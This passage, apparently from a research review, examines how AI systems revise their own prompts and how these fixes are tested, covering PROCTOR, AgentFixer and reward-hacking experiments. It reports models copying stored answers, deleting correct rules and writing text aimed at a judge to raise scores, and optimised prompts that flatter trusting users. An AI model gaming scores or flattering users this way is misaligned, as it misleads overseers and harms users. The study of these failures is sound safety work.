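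Live use gives only a rough idea of whether the rules help. Over 65 days, 464 rules had at least one chance to apply. Kleene cited 259 of them, and 94 led to at least one comment followed by a recorded change to the code. Those records don't show whether the changes were improvements. A rule that passes review may not help, either. In *Admitted Is Not Effective*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2026) had one model propose rules for coding agents and another decide which to admit. The second model admitted 55 of 89 rules, but results on held-out tests did not improve.

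### Retesting the inputs that shaped the revision

AgentX is a system of agents that design and test recommendation models for a company's live services. Before writing code, one agent writes a plan, and many of these plans had the same defects. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent proposed changes to its own planning instructions and to a checklist for repairing plans. A person reviewed and approved the changes.

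The researchers then had the agent write new plans for 40 research papers, once with the old instructions and once with the new ones.

| Measure | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts that passed a structural check | 37.5% (15 of 40) | 95.0% (38 of 40) |
| Faithful to the paper, according to a judge model | 72.5% (29 of 40) | 95.0% (38 of 40) |
| Left out a required mechanism without admitting it | 4 plans | 0 plans |

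These were the same 40 papers whose earlier failures had informed the revision, so this was a regression test. It shows that the new instructions fixed the known failures, but not how often plans for other papers would pass.

The test's one strength, which the back pain study shares, is that the agent also wrote new plans with the old instructions. Only two plans failed with the new instructions, so there were at most two regressions and at least 23 recoveries. That difference is far too large to be chance, and a defect as basic as a missing plan section probably occurs with other papers too.

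The structural check looks only for required elements, so a plan can pass without being good. AgentX also repairs plans that fail, so some of the benefit may be fewer repairs rather than better final models. The researchers describe a stricter procedure for later revisions but report no results from it. The procedure uses held-out cases, including some that already work, and repeated runs of the old instructions to measure random variation.

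The repair for one fault in AgentX left the agent's instructions unchanged. A missing software library had made some experiments crash, and AgentX had classified the crashes as errors in the agent's code. The repair changed the classification so that the system would retry an experiment after such a crash.

### Fifteen detectors and a human author

IBM's AgentFixer searches the logs of an agent system for faults. Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) used it on CUGA, an IBM system in which several agents divide up tasks on websites and in apps. Fifteen detectors check the prompts, inputs and outputs. Some are simple programs that look for faults such as invalid code, and the others use a judge model, which explains each problem and suggests three corrections. Two other tools look for the underlying cause, one by reading the agents' outputs and the other by summarising the detectors' findings.

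One of these tools traced a failure to a field that an agent had called "applications" when the instructions required "available_apps". But the detectors were very sensitive and flagged many harmless deviations, so the researchers gave the combined reports to GPT-4o and asked it which problems to tackle first.

The researchers then changed the prompts themselves. They corrected examples that contradicted the instructions, made variable names consistent, and added checks for omissions and invented details. AgentFixer's suggestions informed these changes, but the experiment doesn't test what happens when a developer applies a model's fixes unaltered.

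The logs came from 24 tasks in the AppWorld benchmark, and the test used 204 tasks from a different benchmark, WebArena. The *p*-values in the table come from applying the paired sign test to the published numbers of fixed and broken tasks.

| Target model | Solved in at least one of three attempts | Average per attempt | Fixed | Broken | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% to 52% | 41% to 45% | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
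| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% to 46% | 32% to 35% | 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Mistral Medium | 35% to 42% | 30% to 34% | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |

Mulian and colleagues conclude that the mid-sized models, Llama and Mistral, gained the most, which is true if a task counts as solved when any of three attempts succeeds. But the average success rate per attempt rose by 3 or 4 percentage points for all three models, and only GPT-4o's improvement is statistically significant by the sign test. The counts of fixed and broken tasks seem to come partly from an earlier version of the new prompts, so they don't match the percentages exactly. The safest conclusion is that the changes helped all three models a little.

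The researchers also compared two tools for diagnosing a failure. One read only the failed run, while the other also read a successful run of the same task by a different model. They judged the second tool's explanation better in 12 of 26 comparisons and no worse in the rest. In one case, an agent asked how many days remained on a Spotify subscription rounded the number incorrectly. The first tool reported only that there was no valid final answer, but the second found the rounding error. Only some prompt optimisers show successes to the proposing model, and this small test is a reason to include successful runs during diagnosis.

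### A prompt change that Anthropic withdrew

Even a company that makes its own models can approve a harmful change to a prompt. In April 2026, Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write long replies. To shorten them in Claude Code, its programming tool, the company added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April.

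Users had been complaining since March that Claude Code had become worse, mainly because of two earlier changes unrelated to the prompt. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one test, the length limit lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

Anthropic writes that "we added" the instruction and doesn't mention a model as its author, so the case is evidence about how companies test prompt changes, not about the quality of model-written fixes. The first round of testing missed the problem because it didn't include a test that the change affected, and running the same tests on more cases might not have helped. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and gradually releases changes that might reduce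 the model's ability.

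## A deployed system whose grading signal failed

Anthropic's first tests missed a harmful prompt change because none of them measured what the change affected. A test can also measure the right thing but score it wrongly. A program that keeps whatever raises the score will then also keep changes that exploit the scoring errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of such failures in systems that review contracts and code, and presents PROCTOR, a system with safeguards against them.

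Wahi is the report's only author and came across the failures while working towards other goals. The report can therefore show that each kind of failure happens, but not how often. It also doesn't compare PROCTOR with a similar system that lacks the safeguards.

### Ten sets of cases and three ways of grading

The failures come from ten suites, each a set of test cases for one job. Nine involve legal and commercial documents, and the tenth involves software.

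| Suites | Cases | What the target model produces | How the system grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two on commercial contracts | 100 and 47 | Edits or findings in free text | A judge model checks them against a written statement of what they should contain |
| Seven on compliance with policy | 9 to 19 each | A verdict on a clause, the offending text and a reason | Programs compare the verdict and the text with a reviewer's, and a judge model compares the reasons |
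| One on code quality | 54 directories of code | Scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as robustness | A program measures the distance from reference scores |

In the code suite, the target model is a judge, and the proposing model rewrites the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to the reference scores.

The compliance labels came from contract reviewers' ordinary work. For the code suite, senior engineers scored only 15 directories. The team then adjusted a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to score the other 39. Agreement with the reference scores is therefore mostly agreement with another model. Wahi acknowledges that this gives a model the kind of authority the report warns against, but explains that the alternative was no benchmark.

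All the models belonged to one company's model family, and each pass rate came from a single run. Rerunning an unchanged suite usually changed the result by at most one case.

### Four roles with separate powers

PROCTOR divides the work of changing a prompt among four roles:

- The *critic* reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not suggest new wording.
- The *author* turns the diagnosis into a small patch, but cannot test or apply it.
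- The *auditor* reads the patch and grades whether it is general, concise, consistent with the rest of the prompt and possible to follow.
- The *coordinator* runs the tests, keeps the records and is the only one that can apply a change.

The critic, author and auditor have no tools and see only what the coordinator sends them. They start fresh in each iteration, so everything the system has learned is in the prompt and the coordinator's records, where a person can read it. Diagnosis is separate from writing because a model that does both may invent an explanation for an edit it was already likely to make.

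So no single model can push a bad change through. But the models all come from one family, so they may still make the same mistakes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) also recommends separating the power to propose from the power to approve, but warns that a different verifier is not necessarily independent.

### A judge that praised a serious fault

Wahi sorts the failures into four classes, starting with errors of judgement by the judge model. In the code suite, one program reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, so it would eventually crash under heavy use. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, and the human expert gave it 1. Another program contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge also gave that one 4 and called its error handling defensive. It had identified the faulty code but counted it as a strength,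 so an instruction to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

A judge can also get the order of importance wrong. One contract clause had a stray semicolon and also broke the company's rules by setting a 36-month initial term with automatic renewal. The target model flagged the 36-month term, but the judge failed its answer for not flagging the semicolon. A human expert sided with the target model.

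Judge models can be too harsh as well as too generous. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave judge models misleading hints about whether an agent had succeeded. On four of five datasets, false hints of failure overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than false hints of success did (53% compared with 14% on a set of research tasks, for example). The fifth dataset showed the opposite pattern. A developer therefore can't correct a judge by assuming it is always too lenient, and has to compare its verdicts with an expert's on the task in question.

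### A broken prompt that won

The second class covers faults in the software around the judge. In an early prototype, the proposing model replaced the code judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then replied in prose without the required scores. The scoring program couldn't read these replies, so it recorded a 3 for every quality without reporting an error. The average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best. A person discovered the problem during an audit.

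For example, suppose experts give three programs scores of 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge gives them 4, 4 and 5. The judge is wrong by 1.33 points on average, while a constant score of 3 is wrong by only 0.67 points, even though it contains no information about the programs. SF Express compared its parcel rules with approving every appeal. Comparing the judge with a constant score in the same way would have revealed the weakness of this measure.

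The reverse also happened. A patch changed the output from a single record to a list, and the scoring program crashed on answers that were entirely correct. The compliance suites had a subtler fault, in the rule for comparing the text that the target model quoted with the text that the reviewer had marked:

overlap = words in both passages / words in either passage

An answer passed if the overlap was at least 0.5. If a reviewer marked a provision of 60 different words and the model quoted only the 25 that mattered, the overlap would be 25/60, or 0.42, and the answer would fail.

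Default values can also be mistaken for human judgments. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) audited a system in which people reviewed synthetic Japanese care notes. The review form never asked how serious an error was, but the software stored every error that reviewers added as "high" severity. The scoring program also returned a perfect 1.0 when it had no cases to calculate a ratio from. Recording such values as missing would prevent both mistakes.

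### A wrong label that removed correct rules

The third class covers errors in the labels. A program converted the contract reviewers' feedback into labels by searching each record for a particular piece of text. If it didn't find that text, it labelled the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer's written comment described a violation.

One agreement lacked tax clauses that were mandatory in its jurisdiction, but the program labelled it compliant. The target model correctly reported the omission, and the judge marked the report as a false alarm. The proposing model then treated this correct answer as an error to fix and deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the system perform worse.

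The wrong label removed a protection from every later contract, whereas in an ordinary test it would have lowered the score by one point. At the clinic, a similar error could store the dermatologist's "unsafe" as "safe", and a proposing model might then delete the question about pregnancy. A developer could look for such errors by comparing labels with the reviewers' comments, and could ask an expert to approve any patch that deletes a rule.

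### Wording written for the judge

The fourth class consists of ways to raise the score without doing the task better. In the compliance suites, the judge that compared reasons favoured certain standard terms. The proposing model changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed introduction full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the target model was no more precise at identifying defects.

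Wahi doesn't say how many explanations these percentages cover. In a suite of 19 cases or fewer, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% can only be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. Unless the figures combine several suites, the two percentages must come from different numbers of explanations. The original 23.1% may also have been too low, because the same kind of judge had failed sound explanations for lacking a standard phrase. Some of the increase could come from the judge now recognising good reasons.

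Scoring the same answers with a different judge can reveal wording tailored to the first. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used feedback from either a lenient or a strict judge to rewrite prompts for Swiss law exams, then tested the prompts on 2,541 new questions with the other judge. Prompts written with the lenient judge's feedback gained 3.5 to 12.1 points with the strict judge, and those written with the strict judge's feedback gained 1.0 to 5.8 points with the lenient one. The strict judge's feedback also led to narrower prompts, such as one with advice about particular articles of the criminal code.

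Gains that remain when a different judge scores the answers probably don't come only from wording that one judge scores highly, but both judges may reward the same irrelevant feature. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that judges from different model families could make the same errors. Elganayni and colleagues checked the legal quality of only the ten answers that had gained most, and all the improved answers were longer than before.

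### A test case that nobody should pass

Target models in early runs also copied stored answers, and they scored 100% on the suite of 47 contract cases. After the team removed the stored answers and the models' access to files, they scored 68.1% (32 cases).

A mistake in the suite had revealed the problem. In one case, the expected answer was that an ordinary full stop was a fatal policy violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, so a perfect score was a sign that something was wrong. Wahi now recommends deliberately including such cases and investigating whenever a model passes one.

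Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that passing a supposedly impossible case is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating, because an ambiguous case or an unrelated software fault could also produce a pass. These cases therefore need checking. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered software tests to contradict the task instructions and had to discard 8.8% of one type and 3.4% of another because the original solution or the unchanged code passed them. Impossible cases also have to stay out of the ordinary score, or the search for a better prompt will favour prompts that pass them.

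After the target model lost access to files, its prompt still included an instruction to read a reference file first, and four cases ran out of time while the model tried to do so. The author added an instruction to skip this step when no files were available, which fixed two of the four. The new instruction came after the old one, and in the other two cases the model acted on the old one first. The author then put the new instruction at the top of the section and stated explicitly that it took priority, which fixed all four. Four cases are very few, but they suggest that a patch can fail because of its position as well as its content.

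### Six rounds of tuning the judge

Wahi reports six rounds of trying to fix a bad judge by improving its instructions. These rounds used the code suite and a simpler process separate from PROCTOR's four roles. An exact match means the judge gave the same score as the reference.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original scoring guide | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
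| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 changed the content of the instructions, and none increased the number of exact matches. Round 6 left the scoring guide unchanged and made the judge give its reasons before its score. According to Wahi, a model that gives the score first will then write reasons to defend it.

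Round 6 had only five more matches than round 5 and three more than the original. Even if it kept every earlier match, a paired sign test would give *p* = 0.06 for the first comparison and 0.25 for the second. The average error also fell, which is encouraging, but every figure comes from a single run.

Earlier studies give some support to putting reasons first. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), judges that wrote an analysis first did better on 85% of the measures than judges that gave a rating first. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), the order also changed how generous a judge was. In one comparison, GPT-4 gave an average score of 5.34 with the reasons first and 3.26 with the score first. Putting reasons first could therefore make a lenient judge worse, so the change needs checking against human scores. The benefit of reasoning also seems to depend on the task. In *Are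 We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges that gave no reasons generally did worse on easy comparisons, but a few of the strongest models did as well or slightly better without them on hard ones.

Rewriting a scoring guide can work. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested it on judges of customer-service conversations. At intervals, a stronger model wrote twelve new scoring guides, and the system kept whichever of these or the current prompt performed best on a small set of cases. In one experiment with a small GPT-5.4 model as the judge, this reduced the average error by 58% compared with the original prompt. When the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations, the error was 12% higher than with the original prompt. After further rewriting, it was again lower, by 25%.

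Kleinkop and colleagues had immediate human scores for every conversation, which a deployed system rarely has. They also tested many candidates, while each of the six rounds on the code suite made one kind of change. These two differences could explain why they succeeded where Wahi did not. Their results also show that a judge can become unreliable when users start sending different cases, even if its model and prompt stay the same.

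Wahi saw a similar loss of accuracy within the code suite. The team had tuned the judge on 15 directories, where it reached 80% agreement. With the same prompt, agreement on all 54 was 51.9%. If the 54 include those 15, the judge matched the labels on 12 of the 15 but only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. But the 15 were apparently the ones the engineers had scored, and a model had labelled the rest. The change of labeller may therefore also have lowered agreement, and the experiment can't separate that effect from overfitting.

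### How PROCTOR accepts a change

After these failures, Wahi concluded that a judge's opinion should count as advice and that fixed checks should be able to overrule it. In PROCTOR, a proposed patch goes through three stages:

1. A program rejects the patch if it adds more than one example, makes more than two edits, tells the target model to use files or commands, or changes the required output format. The limit rises to five edits if the critic has asked for a larger reorganisation.
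2. The auditor reads the patch and accepts or rejects it.
3. The coordinator applies the patch and reruns the training cases. If the pass rate has fallen, the coordinator asks for a repair, and restores the old prompt if three attempts fail.

In Wahi's notation, *S* is the current prompt and *p* is the patch. *M* and *T* equal 1 if the patch passes the program's checks and the auditor's review, and *R* is the pass rate on the training cases. The rule is:

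- apply the patch only if *M*(*p*) = 1 and *T*(*p*) = 1
- keep it only if *R*(*S* with *p*) ≥ *R*(*S*)

The auditor cannot approve a patch that failed the first stage. This order also saves money. In one iteration on the 100-case suite, the critic, author and auditor together used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million.

Because the third stage measures what the target model does, it would have stopped many bad patches, but not necessarily the worst failures described above. In nine of the ten suites, the pass rate depends partly on a judge model, so wording tailored to that judge would raise *R*. Deleting a correct tax rule would also raise *R* if the label was wrong. New test cases would not solve these problems, because a biased judge can make the same error on them, as Wahi points out in the later paper.

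The rule also keeps patches that make no difference. On a suite of 17 cases, it could keep a patch that breaks one case because another case happened to pass on that run.

### Thirteen rejections in about fifty iterations

Wahi counts 13 occasions on which the safeguards rejected or reversed a change, in roughly fifty iterations across all ten suites.

| Reason | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
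| The pass rate fell | 6 | The auditor had approved all six patches |
| The patch told the target model to use files or commands | 3 | The program rejected them before the auditor's review |
| Too many examples | 2 | The author's own instructions allowed more examples than the program did |
| The scoring guide became a placeholder | 1 | A person noticed after the system had selected the prompt |
| A target model passed an unpassable case | 1 | It had obtained the stored answer |

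The total overstates how much the automatic checks prevented. The automatic selection failed on the placeholder prompt, which only the human audit caught. The two patches with too many examples may have been harmless, because the author was following a limit of three while the program enforced a limit of one.

The six falls in the pass rate are the best evidence for testing every patch. In one, the rate dropped from 88.9% to 33.3%, or from eight correct answers to three if this was the nine-case suite that normally scored 88.9%. The auditor had read that patch and found nothing wrong with it. As in the earlier experiment with a remark about honey, reading a prompt was a poor way to predict its effect.

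PROCTOR also sets aside some cases that the critic, author and auditor never see. The coordinator reads only the overall pass rate on these cases, and warns if that rate doesn't rise when the training score does. But the seven compliance suites have fewer than 20 cases each, so they have no held-out cases. Most other held-out sets contain four to eight cases, and Wahi calls their scores "a smoke alarm rather than a measurement".

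The exception is the suite of 100 contract cases, split into 81 for training and 19 held out. After optimisation, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out ones. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim about new cases, and thinks such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. That seems too confident, because 10.5 points is a net gain of only two cases out of 19. One case more or fewer would have made it 15.8 or 5.3 points, and the number of passes on an unchanged suite can vary by one from run to run. The improvement may be real, but it could also be due to chance.

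### Faults that a fixed check cannot find

A program can count examples, but it can't tell whether a rule is true beyond the test cases. Suppose a patch limits contracts to 24 months. A limit taken from company policy would still be correct if every test case changed, but one the author inferred from three failed cases might be wrong for the next contract. The wording could be identical either way, so Wahi leaves it to the auditor to decide whether the rule holds more generally. A person who knows the policy would be better placed to decide, since the auditor may not know where the number came from.

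PROCTOR has stricter requirements for examples, which are easier to copy from the test cases. The author must remove names and dates from an example, rebuild the situation instead of quoting it, and state the principle it illustrates. The auditor also checks for runs of about ten or more consecutive words copied from a training case. These rules make copying harder, but an invented example can still teach a principle that fits only the training cases.

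The auditor introduces another weakness. When it rejects a patch, the author can revise it up to three times, with access to the earlier objections. A patch that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be better tailored to this auditor. The auditor may also favour text from its own model family, a bias discussed earlier.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a general limit on automatic acceptance gates. If proposals can depend on the gate's decisions, any gate that always reaches a decision must sometimes accept a change that is not an improvement or miss one that is. Adding more automatic checks therefore can't eliminate these errors. The theorem doesn't show how often they happen, so it is no reason to give up on gates.

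Wahi lists three failures for which PROCTOR has no fixed remedy. They include a judge that treats a trivial fault as more serious than a major one, and a judge that rejects a sound explanation because the wording is unfamiliar. To reduce leniency, Wahi proposes splitting the judge's work among four models. One lists the facts, one argues for a high score, one argues for a low score, and the fourth decides. A confirmed memory leak would cap the robustness score at 2, however persuasive the case for a higher one. Wahi has not tested this design, and it would still depend on a model to find the leak.

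## Experiments with rewards that can be exploited

Wahi came across scoring errors while working on real systems. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll deliberately built scoring errors into three tasks. Because they knew what each error was, they could measure a model's score separately from its performance on the intended task.

Biddulph and Carroll raised the flawed scores using two methods, GEPA and reinforcement learning. Either method can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a higher score by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the task better. They wanted to find out whether a person could recognise the hacking by reading the new prompt, and whether deleting the relevant text would stop it.

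### Three tasks with built-in flaws

| Environment | Intended task | Flaw in the reward | How to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions correctly | Half the questions include a hint at a wrong answer, and the reward favours that answer | Follow the hint when there is one |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Respond honestly to users with mistaken or speculative ideas | The reward favours agreeing with users who have followed AI advice uncritically | Agree with trusting users and correct sceptical ones |
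| Word Chain | Build a chain of words in which neighbours form phrases (rock and roll, roll the dice), then criticise it | The model that grades the chain also reads the criticism, and may reject links that it faults | Declare every link sound |

The last two flaws could easily arise by accident. A clinic that scored its chatbot by patients' ratings, for example, might reward it for agreeing with them.

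### A strategy that anyone can read

In Targeted Sycophancy, each simulated user has "memories" of past conversations. One optimised prompt contains a procedure for using these memories. If the user checks advice with doctors or lawyers, the target model must treat the user's suspicion as a delusion or a reaction to stress. If the user acts on AI advice without review, the model must confirm the suspicion and cite hidden technology. A sample reply to a trusting user ends, "You are not paranoid; your awareness is your defense." A reader without training in machine learning can see what is wrong with this prompt.

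The models trained by reinforcement learning left less evidence. Developers often look for hacking in the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In this task, the trained models only sometimes wrote in it that they didn't believe the user, and very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

Biddulph and Carroll then compared prompts and trained models that hacked at similar rates. In all three environments, most prompts that caused frequent hacking described it, while the trained models' reasoning mentioned it less consistently. However, the tasks favoured the prompts, because the researchers picked ones in which a model can hack without reasoning about it. Hacking in programming tasks usually takes planning, which tends to appear in the chain of thought, so the prompts' advantage would probably be smaller there.

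A prompt also puts the whole strategy in one place. A chain of thought covers only one task, so someone could read a thousand of them and still not know what the model will do in a rare situation.

### Deleting the unwanted instructions

Next, a model deleted the parts of each prompt that described hacking, and the researchers tested the edited prompts. The flawed score generally fell, performance on the intended task rose, and the target model hacked less often. The post presenting the study gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so it doesn't show how much of the legitimate gain remained.

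The falling score would be a problem for an automatic acceptance gate. With a flawed score like those in these experiments, PROCTOR's rule against a lower pass rate could restore the bad instructions.

Biddulph and Carroll also show what the sycophancy prompt might look like after both shortening and cleaning, a combination they didn't test. It tells the model to reply that there is no scientific evidence, cite causes such as stress and fatigue, and make professional-sounding recommendations such as therapy. This version no longer treats trusting users differently, but it still isn't a good prompt, because deleting the hacking doesn't remove other kinds of overfitting. Every user in this environment has a mistaken or speculative idea, so scepticism is a safe policy there, but a real user whose landlord had hidden a camera would get the same reply.

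### The argument for fixes in text

Biddulph and Carroll call this approach *legible learning*, meaning that the system stores what it has learned in a form people can read. A reviewer can inspect a text fix before it takes effect, delete one sentence from it, or restore the previous version.

Changes to weights are much harder to inspect. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, trained a model to describe such changes in words. They gave it 100 attempts at each change it had not seen before. A judge model accepted at least one description for 2% of changes to knowledge and 16% of changes to behaviour. A reviewer would also have to work out which of the 100 descriptions was correct.

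The contrast isn't absolute. When Chen and colleagues used their system to choose what to prune from a model, the model's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 57.9% to 64.1%. Developers can also restore an old copy of the weights, as they can an old prompt, but this undoes everything the model has learned since that copy was saved. There is no simple way to remove one lesson and keep the others.

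Reading a proposed fix can also expose a fault in the test. If an optimised prompt advises the model to follow hints, the developers should remove the hints from the data. If it advises the model to praise its own word chain, they should hide that commentary from the grader. The stock introduction that raised one judge's scores in Wahi's system was a similar clue. Proposed fixes can also reveal harmless features of a reward. The sycophancy prompts often recommended mental health professionals to sceptical users, and the reward for those users did require the model to suggest talking to a human.

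A commenter on the LessWrong forum post suggested running the search several times and comparing the prompts. An instruction that appears in several runs is more likely to come from the reward than from a lucky edit. Inspecting the prompts is also useful when the scoring rule is sound, because researchers have found that corrupted feedback can make optimised prompts less safe.

### Instructions that look harmless

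In a few cases, the cleaning model deleted the main description of the hacking but left other text that also caused it, so the hacking became less frequent but didn't stop.

In Hinted MMLU, the hint was sometimes a fake Python script that seemed to grade the answers. The sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the target model copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. That instruction appeared in the original prompt among the rules about formatting and tone, far from the procedure for sorting users. A model can also learn to hack from sample replies, without any explicit instruction.

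Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could probably spot such phrases. This seems plausible for the grading script, which is out of place in a prompt for exam questions. A request for technical vocabulary is easier to miss. Removing doubtful phrases one at a time and rerunning the model would be more reliable than reading alone.

*Intriguing properties of language models* reports that seemingly nonsensical strings can often replace ordinary prompts and produce the same behaviour. Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA write a completely uninterpretable prompt, and they don't expect it to unless someone trains the proposing model to do so.

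That expectation may not hold for newer methods. Biddulph and Carroll suggest improving the proposing model with reinforcement learning, and *RLPE* (2026) trains a prompt-writing model this way. If the reward depends only on the target model's score, it does not directly encourage clear prompts, so developers would have to check or reward clarity separately.

A prompt may also omit a hack because the target model already does it without being asked, so a prompt that contains no hacks is weak evidence that the model behaves well or that the reward is sound. An early version of Word Chain asked the model to assess each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no criticism even before optimisation. GEPA therefore didn't need to add an instruction to hide flaws. A later version fixed this by asking for as many reasons as possible that each phrase might be invalid.

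### Prompts that keep growing

Each search produces a single final prompt, so Biddulph and Carroll expect that a person could inspect it closely. In their experiments, however, a model cleaned the prompts. Optimised prompts can also become long. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's final prompts were about twice as long as the first ones. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), which used command-line tasks, a prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195.

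The 103-line version named individual test tasks and gave exact file paths, along with the web server response that the checking program expected. Anyone who read that far could see that the prompt was fitted to the test, which supports the case for legibility. Other long prompts are harder to judge, because one bad rule is easy to overlook in a long list of sensible ones. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), for example, likens its evolved prompts to "a checklist of don'ts" based on the model's particular mistakes.

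Reading every line of a prompt may not be enough if the subject is technical, because an engineer could read the advice without knowing whether it was correct. In *Beyond the Answer*, the algebra prompts came to mention Eisenstein's criterion, a test that can show that a polynomial doesn't factor, and the prompts for science questions mentioned counting loops in quantum field theory.

Biddulph and Carroll also developed an automatic way to shorten prompts by removing text that doesn't contribute to the reward. In the sycophancy example, this removed rules about bold type and headings, which made the procedure for sorting users much easier to see. The shortened text is useful for inspection but risky to deploy, because the method uses the flawed reward to decide what to keep. If the clinic's score ignored pregnancy, the method might delete the instruction to ask about it.

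Limits on editing give only partial protection. As Wahi points out, one edit can replace a large block of text, and many small edits can add up to a large change.

The final prompt also doesn't include the reason for each instruction. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) calls GEPA's search a black box for this reason. In one test on school mathematics, GEPA started from a defective prompt and lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%. A method that attached a labelled hypothesis to each edit reached 87.57%. That method also tested several hypotheses at once and sometimes restarted at random, so the labels may not have caused the improvement, but they give a reviewer a record to check.

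### When training finds more than prompting

In two of the three environments, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues had found that optimised prompts did better on average across their six tasks, so the better method depends on the task. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words.

This limits what developers can learn from a readable prompt. If a developer optimises a prompt to check a reward for flaws and finds nothing suspicious, training a model's weights on the same reward could still lead the model to a hack that the prompt search missed. Wahi discusses a study in which reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes than methods that did not change the weights. The gap was 25-fold in an example about social media engagement, though Wahi warns against applying that figure elsewhere.

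Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap by training a "teacher" model with reinforcement learning and then giving GEPA examples of its work. This raised the prompts' reward even when the examples left out the teacher's reasoning. The reader who suggested repeated searches also proposed comparing the internal activity of the trained and prompted models to learn what the prompt still didn't capture.

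Wahi uses a small calculation to show that prompt changes aren't always safer than training, even though they are weaker. An imaginary model has five possible outputs, with an average true quality of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. One method, standing in for training, can shift the probabilities of the outputs freely. The other, standing in for prompting, can shift them only along one fixed pattern and by a limited amount. Both methods shift the probabilities to raise a flawed score.

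| Flaw in the score | True quality at the start | After the prompt-like method | After the training-like method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates two rare, poor outputs | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Overrates a common, worthless output | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The 0.09 follows from Wahi's formula, at the same optimisation strength as the 0.40. With the first flaw, the limit on the prompt-like method keeps it from concentrating on the bad outputs. With the second, the bad output is already common, so a limited shift can make it dominate. These numbers depend on where Wahi stopped each method, and they don't show how often either case occurs in real models. But the defects experts report are often things the target model already does. For example, the clinic's chatbot already left out the question about pregnancy, and a score that favoured short replies might easily have made the omission more common.

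If a developer later moves the fix into the weights, it loses some of the benefits of text, because the developer can no longer undo part of it by deleting a sentence. Another reader of the post suggested doing this with a cleaned prompt, so that the model wouldn't have to process the prompt in every conversation. A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, another LessWrong post, also warns that replies written under a bad prompt can pass the bad behaviour to a model trained on them, even after some filtering. If a developer trains on replies collected before the prompt was cleaned, correcting the prompt afterwards won't remove what the model learned from them.

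## Whether fixes are still needed after weeks of use and a new model

A text fix is easy to delete, but it is harder to decide when, because the developer may have since switched to a newer model and nobody may remember what the rule was for. Most studies so far tested fixes soon after they were written, so they provide little evidence about whether the fixes still help weeks later.

The best evidence comes from coding agents, because software projects keep a dated record of every change to the agents' instructions. These instructions are usually in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session.

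### Six weeks of one person's rules

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) studies a private collection of text files and small programs for job applications, language study and personal deadlines. Three AI agent tools edited it daily under one set of rules. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's policy was to add a written rule or an automatic check, and log the reason, whenever an agent made a mistake that could plausibly happen again. The agents could change the rules only with the owner's approval.

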